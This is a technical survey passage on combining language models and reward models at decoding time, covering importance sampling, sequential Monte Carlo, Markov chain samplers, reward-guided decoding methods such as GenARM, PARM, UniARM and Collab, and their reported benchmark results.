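A typical response from the target P is about exp(L) times less likely under the proposal q, by the definition of the KL divergence. Adding up the probabilities of all typical responses shows that q produces one about once in exp(L) draws. A sample much smaller than exp(L) therefore probably contains none of these responses, which hold most of P's probability.

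Chatterjee and Diaconis' theorem also depends on how much log(P/q) varies across responses. If its typical spread is s, the required number of samples is within a factor of roughly exp(s) of exp(L), where s may be multiplied by a constant. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the full theorem is more precise than the simple threshold of exp(L).

For text, L usually grows with length. Suppose a response contains 100 independent choices between two styles, and the proposal picks the first style 50% of the time while the target picks it 70% of the time. L is then 8.2, which suggests that about 3,700 samples are needed, give or take a sizeable factor. Verdun and colleagues' constant C is about 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that sample sizes based on the variance of the weights are often much larger than necessary. They also warn against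 judging accuracy by the variance within the sample, since a sample that misses all the important responses can still have low variance.

A better proposal can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent copies of the two-step example, for a total of 200 tokens. If the developer draws from the token-level combination, L is 3.2 and about 24 samples are enough, whereas drawing from one of the two tuned models raises L to 22.3 and the number of samples to about five billion. This reduction is the main argument for using the token-level combination as the proposal, even though it requires running every model during generation.

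### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling wastes effort by finishing responses that already have little chance of being chosen. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps M partial responses, called particles, and replaces the unpromising ones as it goes. All particles start empty with equal weights, and the algorithm repeats three steps until every particle has ended:

1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token drawn from the proposal.
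2. Multiply the particle's weight by the change in its combined score, divided by the proposal's probability for the new token.
3. Compute the effective sample size, (Σ_m W_m)² / Σ_m W_m², where W_m is the weight of particle m. If this has fallen below a set threshold, draw M particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, and give them all equal weights.

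The effective sample size is M when all the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Suppose that five of ten particles have weight 1 and the other five, which start with a as in the two-step example, have weight 0.6. The effective sample size is then 9.4, so with a threshold of 9 the algorithm does not resample. If the models' distributions differed more after a, so that those five particles had weight 0.2, the effective sample size would be 6.9 and the algorithm would resample. On average, only about two of the ten new particles would start with a.

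Chan and colleagues apply SMC to any rule for combining models, including all the generalised means. They score a partial response by applying the rule to the probabilities the models assign to the text so far. The proposal is the token-level version of the same rule. For the logit average, step 2 then multiplies the particle's weight by S(h), whichever token the particle draws. They prove that this proposal minimises the variance of the weight change at each step. If the models have different tokenizers, the algorithm works on bytes instead of tokens.

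With unlimited particles, SMC samples exactly from the response-level combination. With few particles, its samples can be inaccurate, because the score of a partial response does not reflect disagreement between the models on later tokens. In the two-step example, particles starting with a and b have equal weights until the second step. If the models disagreed only many tokens later, resampling for other reasons could already have removed the better openings. Particles copied from the same parent also share their opening words, which reduces the variety of the final sample.

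*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) studies how many particles SMC needs when a separate model scores partial responses. Even with perfect scores, the number of particles must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the response's length. A simple one-particle algorithm would be enough in that case, so the growth comes from SMC itself. Adding a rejection step to SMC removes the problem.

The number of particles needed depends on the task. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) combined one language model with a grammar and further checks on its output. On one task, accuracy rose from 32% with five particles to 42% with ten and 61% with fifty. On another, it stayed at 62% throughout.

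### Tests with two models or two prompts

Chan and colleagues tested their algorithm with the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). They combined either two prompts for the same model or two models with the same prompt, using equal weights and ten particles. The five tasks were sorting words, writing database queries (text-to-SQL), producing data in a required format (JSON), solving arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU). They used 100 examples per task and repeated each test with five random seeds. They measured expected accuracy, which is the share of the particles' total weight on correct answers.

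The table shows the results for two prompts, in per cent.

| Task | Model | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Logit average | Probability average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | Llama | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| Word sorting | Qwen | 13.6 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 9.6 |
| Word sorting | Phi | 26.2 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 27.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | Llama | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | Qwen | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 52.4 |
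| Text-to-SQL | Phi | 36.4 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| JSON | Llama | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| JSON | Qwen | 95.9 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| JSON | Phi | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 86.1 |
| Arithmetic | Llama | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Arithmetic | Phi | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 73.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 71.9 |
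| Multiple choice | Phi | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 74.2 |

The minimum rule beat the probability average in all 15 cases, and the logit average did so in 14 and tied in the other. The minimum rule beat the better prompt in only nine cases, and the logit average did so in only eight. Neither beat it on the multiple-choice questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining prompts helps most when both do moderately well on the same examples. If one prompt already succeeds, or both fail, agreement between them adds little.

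Combining different models could also help. On word sorting, averaging the logits of one pair of models scored 44.2%, compared with 33.6% for averaging their probabilities. No single model with the same prompt scored above 37.1%.

The results for the probability average help check the sampler, because the exact accuracy of an equal average must be the mean of the two prompts' accuracies. With ten particles, the sampler came within 1.5 points of this mean in 11 of the 15 cases. The largest error was in arithmetic with Phi, where the sampler gave 3.9% instead of 10.4%. The logit average also showed by far its largest gain in this case, from 15.4% to 33.1%, so this gain deserves some caution.

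#### Whether better approximation helps

Chan and colleagues also compared SMC with ordinary token-level combination. On word sorting with Phi, SMC raised the logit average's score from 26.2% to 28.5% and the minimum rule's score from 26.6% to 29.0%. Token-level combination barely matched the better prompt.

They estimated how close each run came to the response-level target and compared this with accuracy. For the minimum rule and the logit average, closer approximations mostly went with higher accuracy. For the probability average and the maximum rule, the correlation was weak and usually negative. This fits the bound on probability averages. Most of the improvement came with the first few particles, and accuracy changed little beyond ten particles.

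Resampling made very little difference to accuracy. Chan and colleagues varied the threshold for the minimum rule on three of the tasks, including a setting that never resampled. For any given task and model, accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. For example, Llama's accuracy on word sorting was 43.0% without resampling and 43.2% with a threshold of nine. Plain importance sampling from the token-level combination would therefore have done about as well on these tasks. Their answers are fairly short, so this may not hold for long responses, where the weights have more steps in which to become uneven.

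Running times for the JSON task show what the correction costs. The table gives average seconds per example for two prompts.

| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Token-level combination | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| SMC, 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| SMC, 25 particles | 8.62 | 9.14 |
| SMC, 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Sampling with ten particles took only a little over twice as long as token-level combination, because the particles can run in parallel. Combining models byte by byte was much slower, taking 76 to 155 seconds with ten particles.

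### Learned twists and Markov chains

SMC would work better if the score of a partial response accounted for what is likely to follow. A function that makes this adjustment is called a twist. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the best twist is the expected final score over all completions, which generally takes too much computation, so developers design a twist by hand or learn one. For a logit average, the ideal twist multiplies the score of the text so far by the agreement factor F. If F were known exactly, the algorithm could choose every token with the right probability and would need only one particle.

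*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes how to learn twists for targets that score only finished text, using a contrastive method related to density ratio estimation. This requires an extra training run for the chosen target. If the weights on the objectives are adjustable, the twist would also need to take them as input, as Hunt and colleagues' learned correction does.

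Markov chain methods start with a complete response and revise it repeatedly. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, picks a random position in the current response y, discards everything after it, and lets the base model write a new ending. It accepts the new response y′ with probability

min{ 1, exp([r(x, y′) − r(x, y)]/β) · |y|/|y′| },

where |y| is the length of y in tokens. If the lengths are equal, the method always accepts a higher reward, and at β = 0.1 it accepts a drop of 0.1 with probability 37%. Over many steps, the responses follow the ideal distribution π_r. The base model's probabilities cancel in the formula, so the method needs only continuations and reward scores.

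Faria and Smith tested QAlign with one reward model at a time. With a reward model trained for arithmetic, QAlign raised accuracy on GSM8K by 35% relative to a single answer, and it kept improving with more computation, while best-of-N did not. To sample from a combination of tuned models, a developer could replace r/β with the weighted sum of their log-ratios, but every tuned model would have to score each new ending. The steps must also run one after another, and successive responses share their openings, so the chain can take a long time to move between very different answers.

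In *Mix and Match* (2022), Mireshghallah and colleagues designed a Markov chain for several scorers. They take a weighted sum of the scorers' outputs, which is equivalent to a product of experts. The scorers can be black boxes that return only a number. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) describes each step as masking one randomly chosen token and proposing a replacement. This requires a model that can fill in masked words. Chan and colleagues prefer SMC partly because it doesn't have to re-evaluate the whole text after each change.

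### Tests on conflicting preferences

Chan and colleagues combine general models and prompts that are all meant to produce the same correct answer, so agreement is a useful sign of quality. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model are tuned for different goals, and the responses on which they agree could be good compromises or merely bland. Chan and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or dialogue, so their results don't show which is more common.

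The closest test on conflicting preferences uses a form of best-of-N. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, drew 16 candidates for each block of 16 tokens from a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They kept the candidate with the highest weighted sum of two value functions, which estimate how helpful and how harmless the finished response will be. They tried equal weights and RMOD, a method that adjusts the weights at each block to favour the objective that is doing worst.

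Each method's score was the lower of its two rewards. Both forms of blockwise selection scored higher than multi-objective decoding, which averages the logits of separately tuned models, and rewarded soups, which averages their parameters. GPT-4o also rated the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the lower of each response's two ratings was used to compare it with the untuned model's response. Blockwise selection with equal weights won 57.6% of these comparisons and RMOD won 59.1%, while a single model trained on both rewards by reinforcement learning won 54.6%.

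Selecting short blocks worked better than selecting longer ones. Choosing among 16 candidates moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most 1.8, but with short blocks the developer makes this choice many times in one response, and the total can reach about 28. Verdun and colleagues' analysis of a simplified reward supports this, since best-of-N becomes inefficient when it selects long sequences all at once. On another dataset, however, blocks of 16 or 32 tokens did best, and Son and colleagues suggest that value functions struggle to tell shorter ones apart. Blockwise selection with equal weights took 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 for best-of-16 over whole responses and 0.32 for a single response.

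Son and colleagues' method always takes the highest-scoring block and uses value functions instead of tuned models, so it does not test sampling from the combined distribution. Their comparison may also put multi-objective decoding at a disadvantage. The single model they trained on both rewards had a KL divergence of 336 from the untuned model. If the separately tuned models had moved as far, averaging their logits was probably less reliable. Correcting the result by importance sampling from the untuned model would be infeasible at that distance, since it would take about exp(336) draws.

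## Combining reward models to guide one frozen model

A developer who has reward models instead of tuned language models can keep one language model frozen and shift its predictions as it writes. The value function V(h) = β log E[exp(r/β)], where the expectation is over the reference model's completions of the text h, gives the ideal shift. Sampling each token v from

P(v | h) ∝ π_ref(v | h) · exp(V(h, v)/β)

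produces exactly the optimal distribution over whole responses. With several objectives, r is the weighted sum Σ_i w_i r_i. But an ordinary reward model gives V only for a finished response, whose value is its reward. For every earlier token, the decoder needs an estimate.

### Three ways to score an unfinished response

The estimate that takes the least compute comes from running the reward model on the unfinished text. ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) multiplies this score by a constant and adds the result to the frozen model's logits. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on finished responses can give unfinished ones any score, because the training loss doesn't involve them. For example, a reward model could fit the data perfectly while scoring every unfinished text zero, in which case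 ARGS would leave the frozen model's logits unchanged until the last token.

Real reward models give some signal on partial text, but it is unreliable. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) tested ARGS on long answers and had to lower its constant from the usual 1.5 to 0.4 because the higher value led to gibberish.

Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on the openings of responses. They cut the preferred and rejected responses to the same length and label the preferred response's opening as preferred. With unlimited data, the difference between two openings' scores determines the probability that a response starting with one beats a response starting with the other. The resulting decoder still doesn't match any single tuned model. Its distribution for token i is proportional to the ratio of probabilities from two different optimal models, the first tuned on openings of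 i tokens and the second on openings of i − 1 tokens.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores an opening by its best possible completion. An extra training loss pushes the score of each opening towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. The best completion's score is the limit of V as β approaches zero. At larger β it overestimates V, because the best completion may be one that the model would almost never write.

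The second approach completes the response after each candidate token and scores the result. The score depends on which model writes the completion. If the frozen model writes it, the score is too low for openings that a guided model would finish well, so *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses a model already tuned for the target reward. At each step, the method takes several likely tokens from the tuned model, estimates the average reward Q after each one, and multiplies the token's probability under the tuned model by exp(Q/α), where α sets the strength of the guidance.

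This counts the reward twice, because the tuned model's probabilities already reflect it. For the last token, the result is the same as tuning with 1/β + 1/α in place of 1/β, so part of any gain may come from stronger tuning. The method also works with a model tuned for another reward r′. The formula for the optimal model implies that weighting that model's completions by exp((r − r′)/β) makes them follow the distribution of a model tuned for r.

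The third approach is to train a model that scores tokens directly. Xu and colleagues compared their version, GenARM, with the other two approaches on 300 dialogue prompts, using language and reward models with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each method's answers against those of a model tuned with DPO.

| Method | What it scores | Wins plus half of ties against DPO | Time for 128 tokens |
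|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | The unfinished text | 26.9% | 7.7 s |
| Transfer Q | A short completion | 33.7% | 130.5 s |
| GenARM | Each token, with a learned reward | 51.4% | 7.3 s |

The comparison understates what full completions could achieve. To save time, Transfer Q generated only 20 more tokens for each candidate, so its reward model often scored unfinished text. A learned score also needs its own training, but this takes little extra time. GenARM's reward model took 12,162 seconds to train, compared with 11,722 for an ordinary one of about the same size.

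### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate network to estimate the reward that the frozen model would earn on average if it finished the text:

U(h) = E[r(x, y) | h], with y completed by π_ref.

They call U a value function too, but it is not the V of the ideal rule, which averages exp(r/β) instead of r.

They describe two ways to train the network. In the first, CD-FUDGE, the frozen model writes complete responses and the reward model scores them. The network then learns to predict the final score from every opening of each response, with squared error as the loss. The same opening can lead to different scores, and predicting their mean minimizes the squared error.

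The second method, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a text is the average value of its one-token extensions:

U(h) = Σ_v π_ref(v | h) · U(h, v).

The network learns to match the right-hand side, which it computes from its own current estimates, and to match the actual reward at the end of a response. CD-Q can therefore learn from responses that the frozen model did not write, but training requires the frozen model's next-token probabilities.

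During generation, the decoder adds λU(h, v) to the frozen model's logit for each token v. If U is 0.5 higher for one token than for another and λ = 2, the odds of the first token over the second rise by a factor of about 2.7. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule maximises λ times the expected value of the next token, minus the KL divergence from the frozen model at that step.

This objective assumes that the frozen model will write the rest of the response, but the guided model will write it. Suppose that after token a the frozen model earns a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and after token b it always earns 1. U is 1 in both cases, but at β = 1, V is 1.43 after a and 1 after b, because a guided model can steer towards the better ending after a. If the frozen model gives the two tokens equal probability, the ideal model picks token a 61% of the time, while controlled decoding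 picks it 50% of the time. When rewards vary little compared with β, V exceeds U by about the variance of the reward divided by 2β, so the two agree when β is large.

#### When adding value functions is exact

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

E[ Σ_i w_i r_i | h ] = Σ_i w_i U_i(h).

A developer can train one value function per reward and add them with any weights at inference. If each value function is accurate, the weighted sum equals the value function for the rewards combined with the same weights, and the decoder exactly optimises the token-level objective. Zhang, Wang and Zou relied on the same property when they changed the training objective for diffusion models.

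In the two-step example, averaging the tuned models' logits put the probability of token *a* at 50% instead of the correct 37.5%. The average of the two rewards is −0.51 after *a* and zero after *b*, whatever token comes next. With λ = 1, adding the value functions multiplies the probability of *a* by exp(−0.51) = 0.6 before normalising, which gives 37.5%. This is exact because the combined reward doesn't vary between completions of the same first token. When it does vary, as in the example with rewards of 0 and 2, the sum is still exact for the token-level objective but not for whole responses.

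The sum also requires every value function to be defined for the same model completing the text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses Transfer Q to estimate the value for each reward, with a different tuned model completing the text for each reward. The sum of these estimates tends to be too high, because a single response cannot follow every tuned model at once.

The property also does not carry over to combinations other than weighted sums. Suppose a developer wants to maximise the lower of two rewards, and the frozen model's finished response will have rewards of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability. Both value functions are 0.5, so the lower of the two is 0.5, but the lower reward of every finished response is 0.

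Differences in reward scale distort the weights here too. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) chooses among candidate continuations. It normalises each reward model's scores across the candidates, so that rescaling a reward no longer changes the effect of the weights.

#### How well it works

Mudgal and colleagues tested their method with small PaLM 2 models. Their value functions were noisier than the reward model they learned from. On held-out pairs of finished responses, the reward model picked the one people preferred 70.9% of the time, compared with about 63% for the value functions. Adding the values to the logits at each token barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness over the other methods. Using the values to choose among several sampled blocks of text worked much better, although it didn't match best-of-N.

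A value function trained on the smallest PaLM 2 model also guided two larger ones about as well as best-of-N. The definition of U does not guarantee this transfer, since a different frozen model will finish the text differently.

Their test with several objectives was narrow. They combined one value function for both helpfulness and harmlessness with another for length. The first alone made responses longer. Giving length a negative weight shortened them, but they then won fewer comparisons. The developer could make this trade-off without retraining. However, the test used blockwise selection, so it does not show how well adding the values works at each token, and it did not set helpfulness against harmlessness.

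*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) also guides a frozen model by choosing among candidate continuations, using a reward model that scores each step of a response. Guiding the model with the reward model for one objective consistently improved that objective and left the others close to their original levels.

### Autoregressive reward models

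GenARM's reward model has the same architecture as a language model. If ρ(v | h) is the probability it gives to token v, the reward for a response is its log-probability:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log ρ(y_t | x, y_{<t}).

Every token thus gets its own score, and one pass through the model scores the whole vocabulary. The training data are the usual pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, and the loss is

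−log σ( β_r log ρ(y_w | x) − β_r log ρ(y_l | x) ),

where β_r is a constant that sets the scale of the reward. This is the DPO loss without the reference model. Xu and colleagues trained such a model on harmlessness data and found that it gave high scores to words such as "respect" and "kind" in a harmless answer, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in a harmful one.

To guide a frozen model π_B with several such reward models, the decoder samples each token from

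π_B(v | h) · Π_i ρ_i(v | h)^{α_i/β},

normalised over the vocabulary. The α_i are the user's weights and β sets the overall strength. In terms of logits, the decoder adds α_i/β times each reward model's log-probabilities to those of the frozen model.

#### Comparison with the density-ratio rule

The density-ratio rule for steering the same frozen model, π_B · Π_i (π_i/π_ref)^{w_i}, divides each tuned model by the reference model. GenARM uses its reward models without this division. Xu and colleagues justify the omission by proving that every reward function equals the log-probabilities of exactly one model, up to a constant for each prompt. Exponentiating the reward of every response and normalising gives that model. If ρ_i were this model, it would contain only the reward, with no reference model to divide out.

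The proof needs a limit on response length. Without one, a bounded reward gives an infinite sum, which cannot be normalised. Even with a limit, unless the reward penalised meaningless strings very heavily, the exact ρ_i would give them most of the probability because they vastly outnumber sensible ones.

Real reward models are unlikely to look like this. Xu and colleagues train theirs from an ordinary language model, on preference data with few meaningless strings, so it probably keeps much of that model's tendency to give fluent text high probability. The rule then counts fluency twice, much as the plain product counts the reference model once for every tuned model.

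The three-token example shows how large the effect could be. With weights of one half, the density-ratio rule gives the tokens probabilities of 0.462, 0.462 and 0.077. GenARM gives the same result if its reward models contain only the rewards. If they also contain the whole reference model, so that they equal the two tuned models, GenARM gives 0.655, 0.327 and 0.018. Token 1 is then twice as likely as token 2 only because the reference model favoured it.

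Leaving out the division also has advantages. The developer runs one fewer model, and no model has a negative exponent, so small errors on unlikely tokens aren't magnified. Xu and colleagues add that their reward models can guide any frozen model, whereas DPO ties the result to the model chosen for training. That is true of the DPO model itself, but proxy tuning shows that the log-ratio can steer other models, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

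GenARM is also approximate even with a single reward, because it multiplies two different models token by token and leaves out the agreement factor for the text still to come. By contrast, a single tuned model with weight one already has the right next-token probabilities.

#### Results with two objectives

Xu and colleagues' method, GenARM, guided Alpaca-7B with two reward models, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In GPT-4's judgements on 500 prompts, this gave better trade-offs than averaging the parameters of two DPO models. It performed about as well as retraining with reinforcement learning for each weighting of the two goals. When a user asked how to post tweets that appear to come from the president, the model tuned only for helpfulness explained how, and the one tuned for harmlessness advised against it. With the two reward models weighted equally, GenARM advised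 against impersonation but suggested a parody account.

In this test, the helpfulness model used β_r = 0.5 and the harmlessness model used β_r = 0.01, so their scores had different scales and the coefficients needed adjusting by hand. As the helpfulness coefficient rose from 0 to 1, the harmlessness coefficient fell from 5 to 0. Coefficients that summed to one would have covered a different set of trade-offs.

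GenARM also worked with larger frozen models. In a test on general preferences, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guiding a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model recovered more than 70% of the gain from tuning the large model with DPO.

### Training one reward model for every weighting

Lin and colleagues object that GenARM trains its reward models separately. The models' scores may conflict when added, so the output may not match the requested weights. PARM replaces these models with one autoregressive reward model that takes the weights as input.

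PARM keeps the original parameters θ_0 of a language model and learns a small correction that depends on the weights α:

θ(α) = θ_0 + s · B · W(α) · A.

Here s is a constant, and A and B are thin matrices that PARM shares across all weightings. W(α) is a small square matrix, eight by eight in the main experiments. One half of its diagonal is a fixed block for features common to all objectives, and a linear layer computes the block in the other half from α. At each training step, PARM draws a random α, computes the preference loss on each objective's data, and minimises the α-weighted sum of these losses. At inference, it computes θ(α) for the user's weights and guides the frozen model with the single resulting reward model.

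If every reward model were exact, the weighted sum of their rewards would be the reward the user asked for, even when the objectives conflict. The problems with adding rewards must therefore come from errors in the reward models, differences in scale, or combining token by token. Xu and colleagues note that, under one model of how people form preferences, log ρ is the advantage of choosing a token, so adding several of these scores has the same flaw as adding tuned models' log-ratios. PARM's joint training could help because it learns from the combined loss directly.

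Joint training also changes what the weights mean. Suppose one reward model scores response A 4 points above response B, and another scores B 1 point above A. With a weight of one half on each, the combined reward favours A by 1.5 points, which gives A an 82% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. PARM's loss averages the two objectives' preference probabilities for A, 98% and 27%, which gives 63%, or a lead of only 0.5 points. This makes it harder for an objective with large reward differences to dominate the others, but the model learns less about how much higher a response scores on each objective than about how often it scores higher.

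#### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Lin and colleagues trained all their methods from Alpaca-7B on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested eleven weightings and scored the answers with two existing reward models. They also used the same small models to steer the frozen Alpaca-65B. For MOD, which averages tuned models' logits, they used the density-ratio version at this size. The table gives hypervolume and mean inner product, and higher is better for both.

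| Method | 7B: hypervolume | 7B: mean inner product | 65B: hypervolume | 65B: mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 69.79 | 1.40 | – | – |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 121.73 | 3.46 |

PARM did best on both measures at both sizes. At 65B, GenARM can be compared directly with MOD, which divides out a reference model, and neither did better than the other on both measures.

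The experiment does not isolate the effect of separate training. PARM trained for two epochs and the other methods for one. Both of GenARM's reward models used β_r = 0.01, with weights that summed to one, so GenARM lacked the hand-adjusted coefficients that Xu and colleagues used, and part of its low mean inner product may reflect poor calibration. The method of conditioning on the weights also matters. With an older method, a jointly trained reward model reached only 101.81 and 1.62 at 7B.

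PARM's advantage was larger with three objectives. Lin and colleagues added humour as the third and used reward models with 1.1 billion parameters to guide a frozen Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters. PARM reached a hypervolume of 82.12 and a mean inner product of 1.42. GenARM reached 44.38 and 0.93, and the density-ratio version of MOD scored almost the same, at 42.92 and 0.92.

PARM's remedy loses much of the benefit of combining separately trained models. The developer needs the preference data for every objective at once and must retrain the reward model to add an objective. A developer who has only separately trained reward models from different groups cannot use PARM. The method is closer to training a single model that takes the objectives' weights as input, except that the trained model is a small reward model and the large language model stays frozen.

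#### UniARM

In UniARM, Xie and colleagues keep the single reward model but change how the weights affect it. They argue that PARM's separate features for each objective become entangled with one another and with the shared features. UniARM extracts only shared features. It computes two vectors from the user's weights, multiplies these features by one and adds the other, so the weights change how strongly each feature counts.

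They add a second training loss. For each set of user weights, they score both responses in a pair with existing reward models, add the weighted scores, and label the response with the higher total as preferred. This partly restores the information about preference strength that PARM's averaged losses leave out, but it requires a reward model for every objective.

Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness.

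| Method | 7B: hypervolume | 7B: mean inner product | 65B: hypervolume | 65B: mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 68.54 | 1.61 | – | – |
| MOD | 88.73 | 2.36 | – | – |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

PARM again beat the older methods on both measures, which makes the advantage of joint training more credible. At 7B, GenARM's hypervolume hardly changed, but its mean inner product rose from 0.80 to 1.78, which moved it from below parameter averaging to above it. How poorly GenARM follows the weights therefore depends heavily on the details of the test.

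Most of UniARM's improvement comes from the new architecture, since it still reached 123.53 and 3.23 at 7B without the second loss. The gain was smaller on a three-objective task, in which 7B reward models guided a frozen 13B Tulu 2 model. UniARM reached 125.62 and 1.34, compared with 119.16 and 1.21 for PARM and 97.37 and 1.07 for GenARM.

Other work keeps the separate reward models but changes how it weights them. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, for example, treats the weighting as a game between objectives.

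### Switching between tuned models

A developer can also use reward estimates to choose which of several tuned models generates the next token. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) assumes the developer has a reward model for the target and several tuned models whose own rewards are unknown. For several objectives, the target could be a weighted sum of rewards.

At each token, every model j proposes its ten most likely tokens. For each proposed token v, Collab estimates

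J_j(h, v) = E[r_target | h, v, with model j writing the rest] − α · KL(π_j(· | h) ‖ π_ref(· | h)).

It outputs the token with the highest J among all the models' proposals, and every model then continues from the extended text. The KL term penalizes a model whose next-token predictions are far from the reference model's.

Collab needs a reward function that can score completed text, whereas multi-objective decoding averages logits and needs no reward function. However, Collab doesn't require the tuned models to share a KL strength or a reward scale, since it uses them only to propose tokens and to complete responses. It can also find compromises. In the earlier example with four responses and a KL penalty, both tuned models ranked the compromise D second. D would be among the proposals, and Collab would choose it for its higher average reward.

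If the estimates were exact, α were 0 and every token were a candidate, switching would do at least as well as the best single model. Suppose model j has the highest estimate after the chosen token. That estimate is the average of model j's estimates over its own next tokens, so at least one next token has an estimate at least as high. The highest estimate therefore never falls as the text grows, and at the end it equals the actual reward.

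Choosing the best sequence of switches would require planning over all future tokens, which Chakraborty and colleagues call infeasible. They call it a "crude proxy" to assume that one model will write the rest of the response. This assumption undervalues an opening whose best continuation would need more than one model. Adding estimates from separately tuned models instead overvalues openings, because it assumes that each objective will get its preferred continuation.

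Their theorem covers α above zero. It assumes that each model is optimal for its own reward r_j with KL strength β, and bounds the shortfall from the optimal policy for the target by

min_j [ δ_j + α · KL(π_j ‖ π_ref) ] + β · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref),

where δ_j is the largest difference between r_target and r_j over possible completions. The first KL divergence compares next-token predictions, and the second compares the distributions of the optimal policy and the reference model over the remaining text. The bound is smaller when some model's reward is close to the target. It is hard to use in practice because the r_j are unknown, and the last term remains even if one of the models was tuned for exactly the target reward. An upper bound on the shortfall also doesn't show that switching beats the best single model, as Chakraborty and colleagues suggest it does.

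#### Tests of switching

The experiments used seven set-ups, each with two open models. Most of the models had seven billion parameters, and they included Zephyr, Starling and Dolphin. A separate reward model supplied the target. Four set-ups used general questions and conversations, and three used prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two baselines were Transfer Q guiding each model alone and a form of best-of-N that sampled from both models.

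GPT-4 rated Collab's answers at least as highly as those of either single model in 55% to 72% of comparisons, and at least as highly as those of best-of-N in 50% to 74%. Ties count in Collab's favour, so at 50% it lost half of the comparisons. Collab's average reward was up to 1.56 times that of the best competing decoding method, but this ratio is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

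Switching worked best between models that differed. It gave poor results with two similar models, and adding more diverse models raised the average reward. This makes sense because similar models propose similar tokens, which leaves little to choose from.

Collab's tests measured success on one target reward and did not vary the balance between objectives, so they give no Pareto front to compare with PARM's or MOD's. In one published example with conflicting preferences, a user asked about legal options for trying a hallucinogenic drug with a shaman. The helpful model mentioned retreats in South America, and the harmless model explained the law and suggested meditation or therapy. Collab's answer warned about arrest and said there were no legal options in the United States, but it left out both models' useful suggestions. Choosing the best-scoring token at every step does not ensure that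 the finished answer keeps the good parts of each model's answer.

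## How close the combination comes to training on the combined objective

If every component were perfectly tuned and the decoder combined whole responses, averaging logits would give exactly the model that training on the weighted reward aims to produce. Neither condition holds in practice, so researchers have to measure the gap, most directly by training a model on the weighted reward and comparing the combination with it. Most experiments compare only the rewards for the two models' answers. A stricter test also compares the models' probabilities, because quite different text can receive the same reward.

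### Multi-objective decoding

In 2024, Shi and colleagues ran the first broad test of multi-objective decoding (MOD), which picks the token with the highest weighted average of logits. They compared it with retraining on the weighted reward and with rewarded soups, a method proposed by Ramé and colleagues in 2023 that averages the parameters θ_i of the individual models to get one model with parameters Σ_i w_i θ_i.

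They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts, then used PPO to tune one copy for summary quality and another for faithfulness. Across eleven weightings, MOD generally gave better trade-offs than either alternative. Retraining should do at least as well as MOD, since a perfectly retrained model would match the ideal combination. But each PPO run lasted only 100 batches, so the retrained models had probably not reached their optimum. The task was also an easy case, since Lee and colleagues found little conflict between quality and faithfulness on this kind of task.

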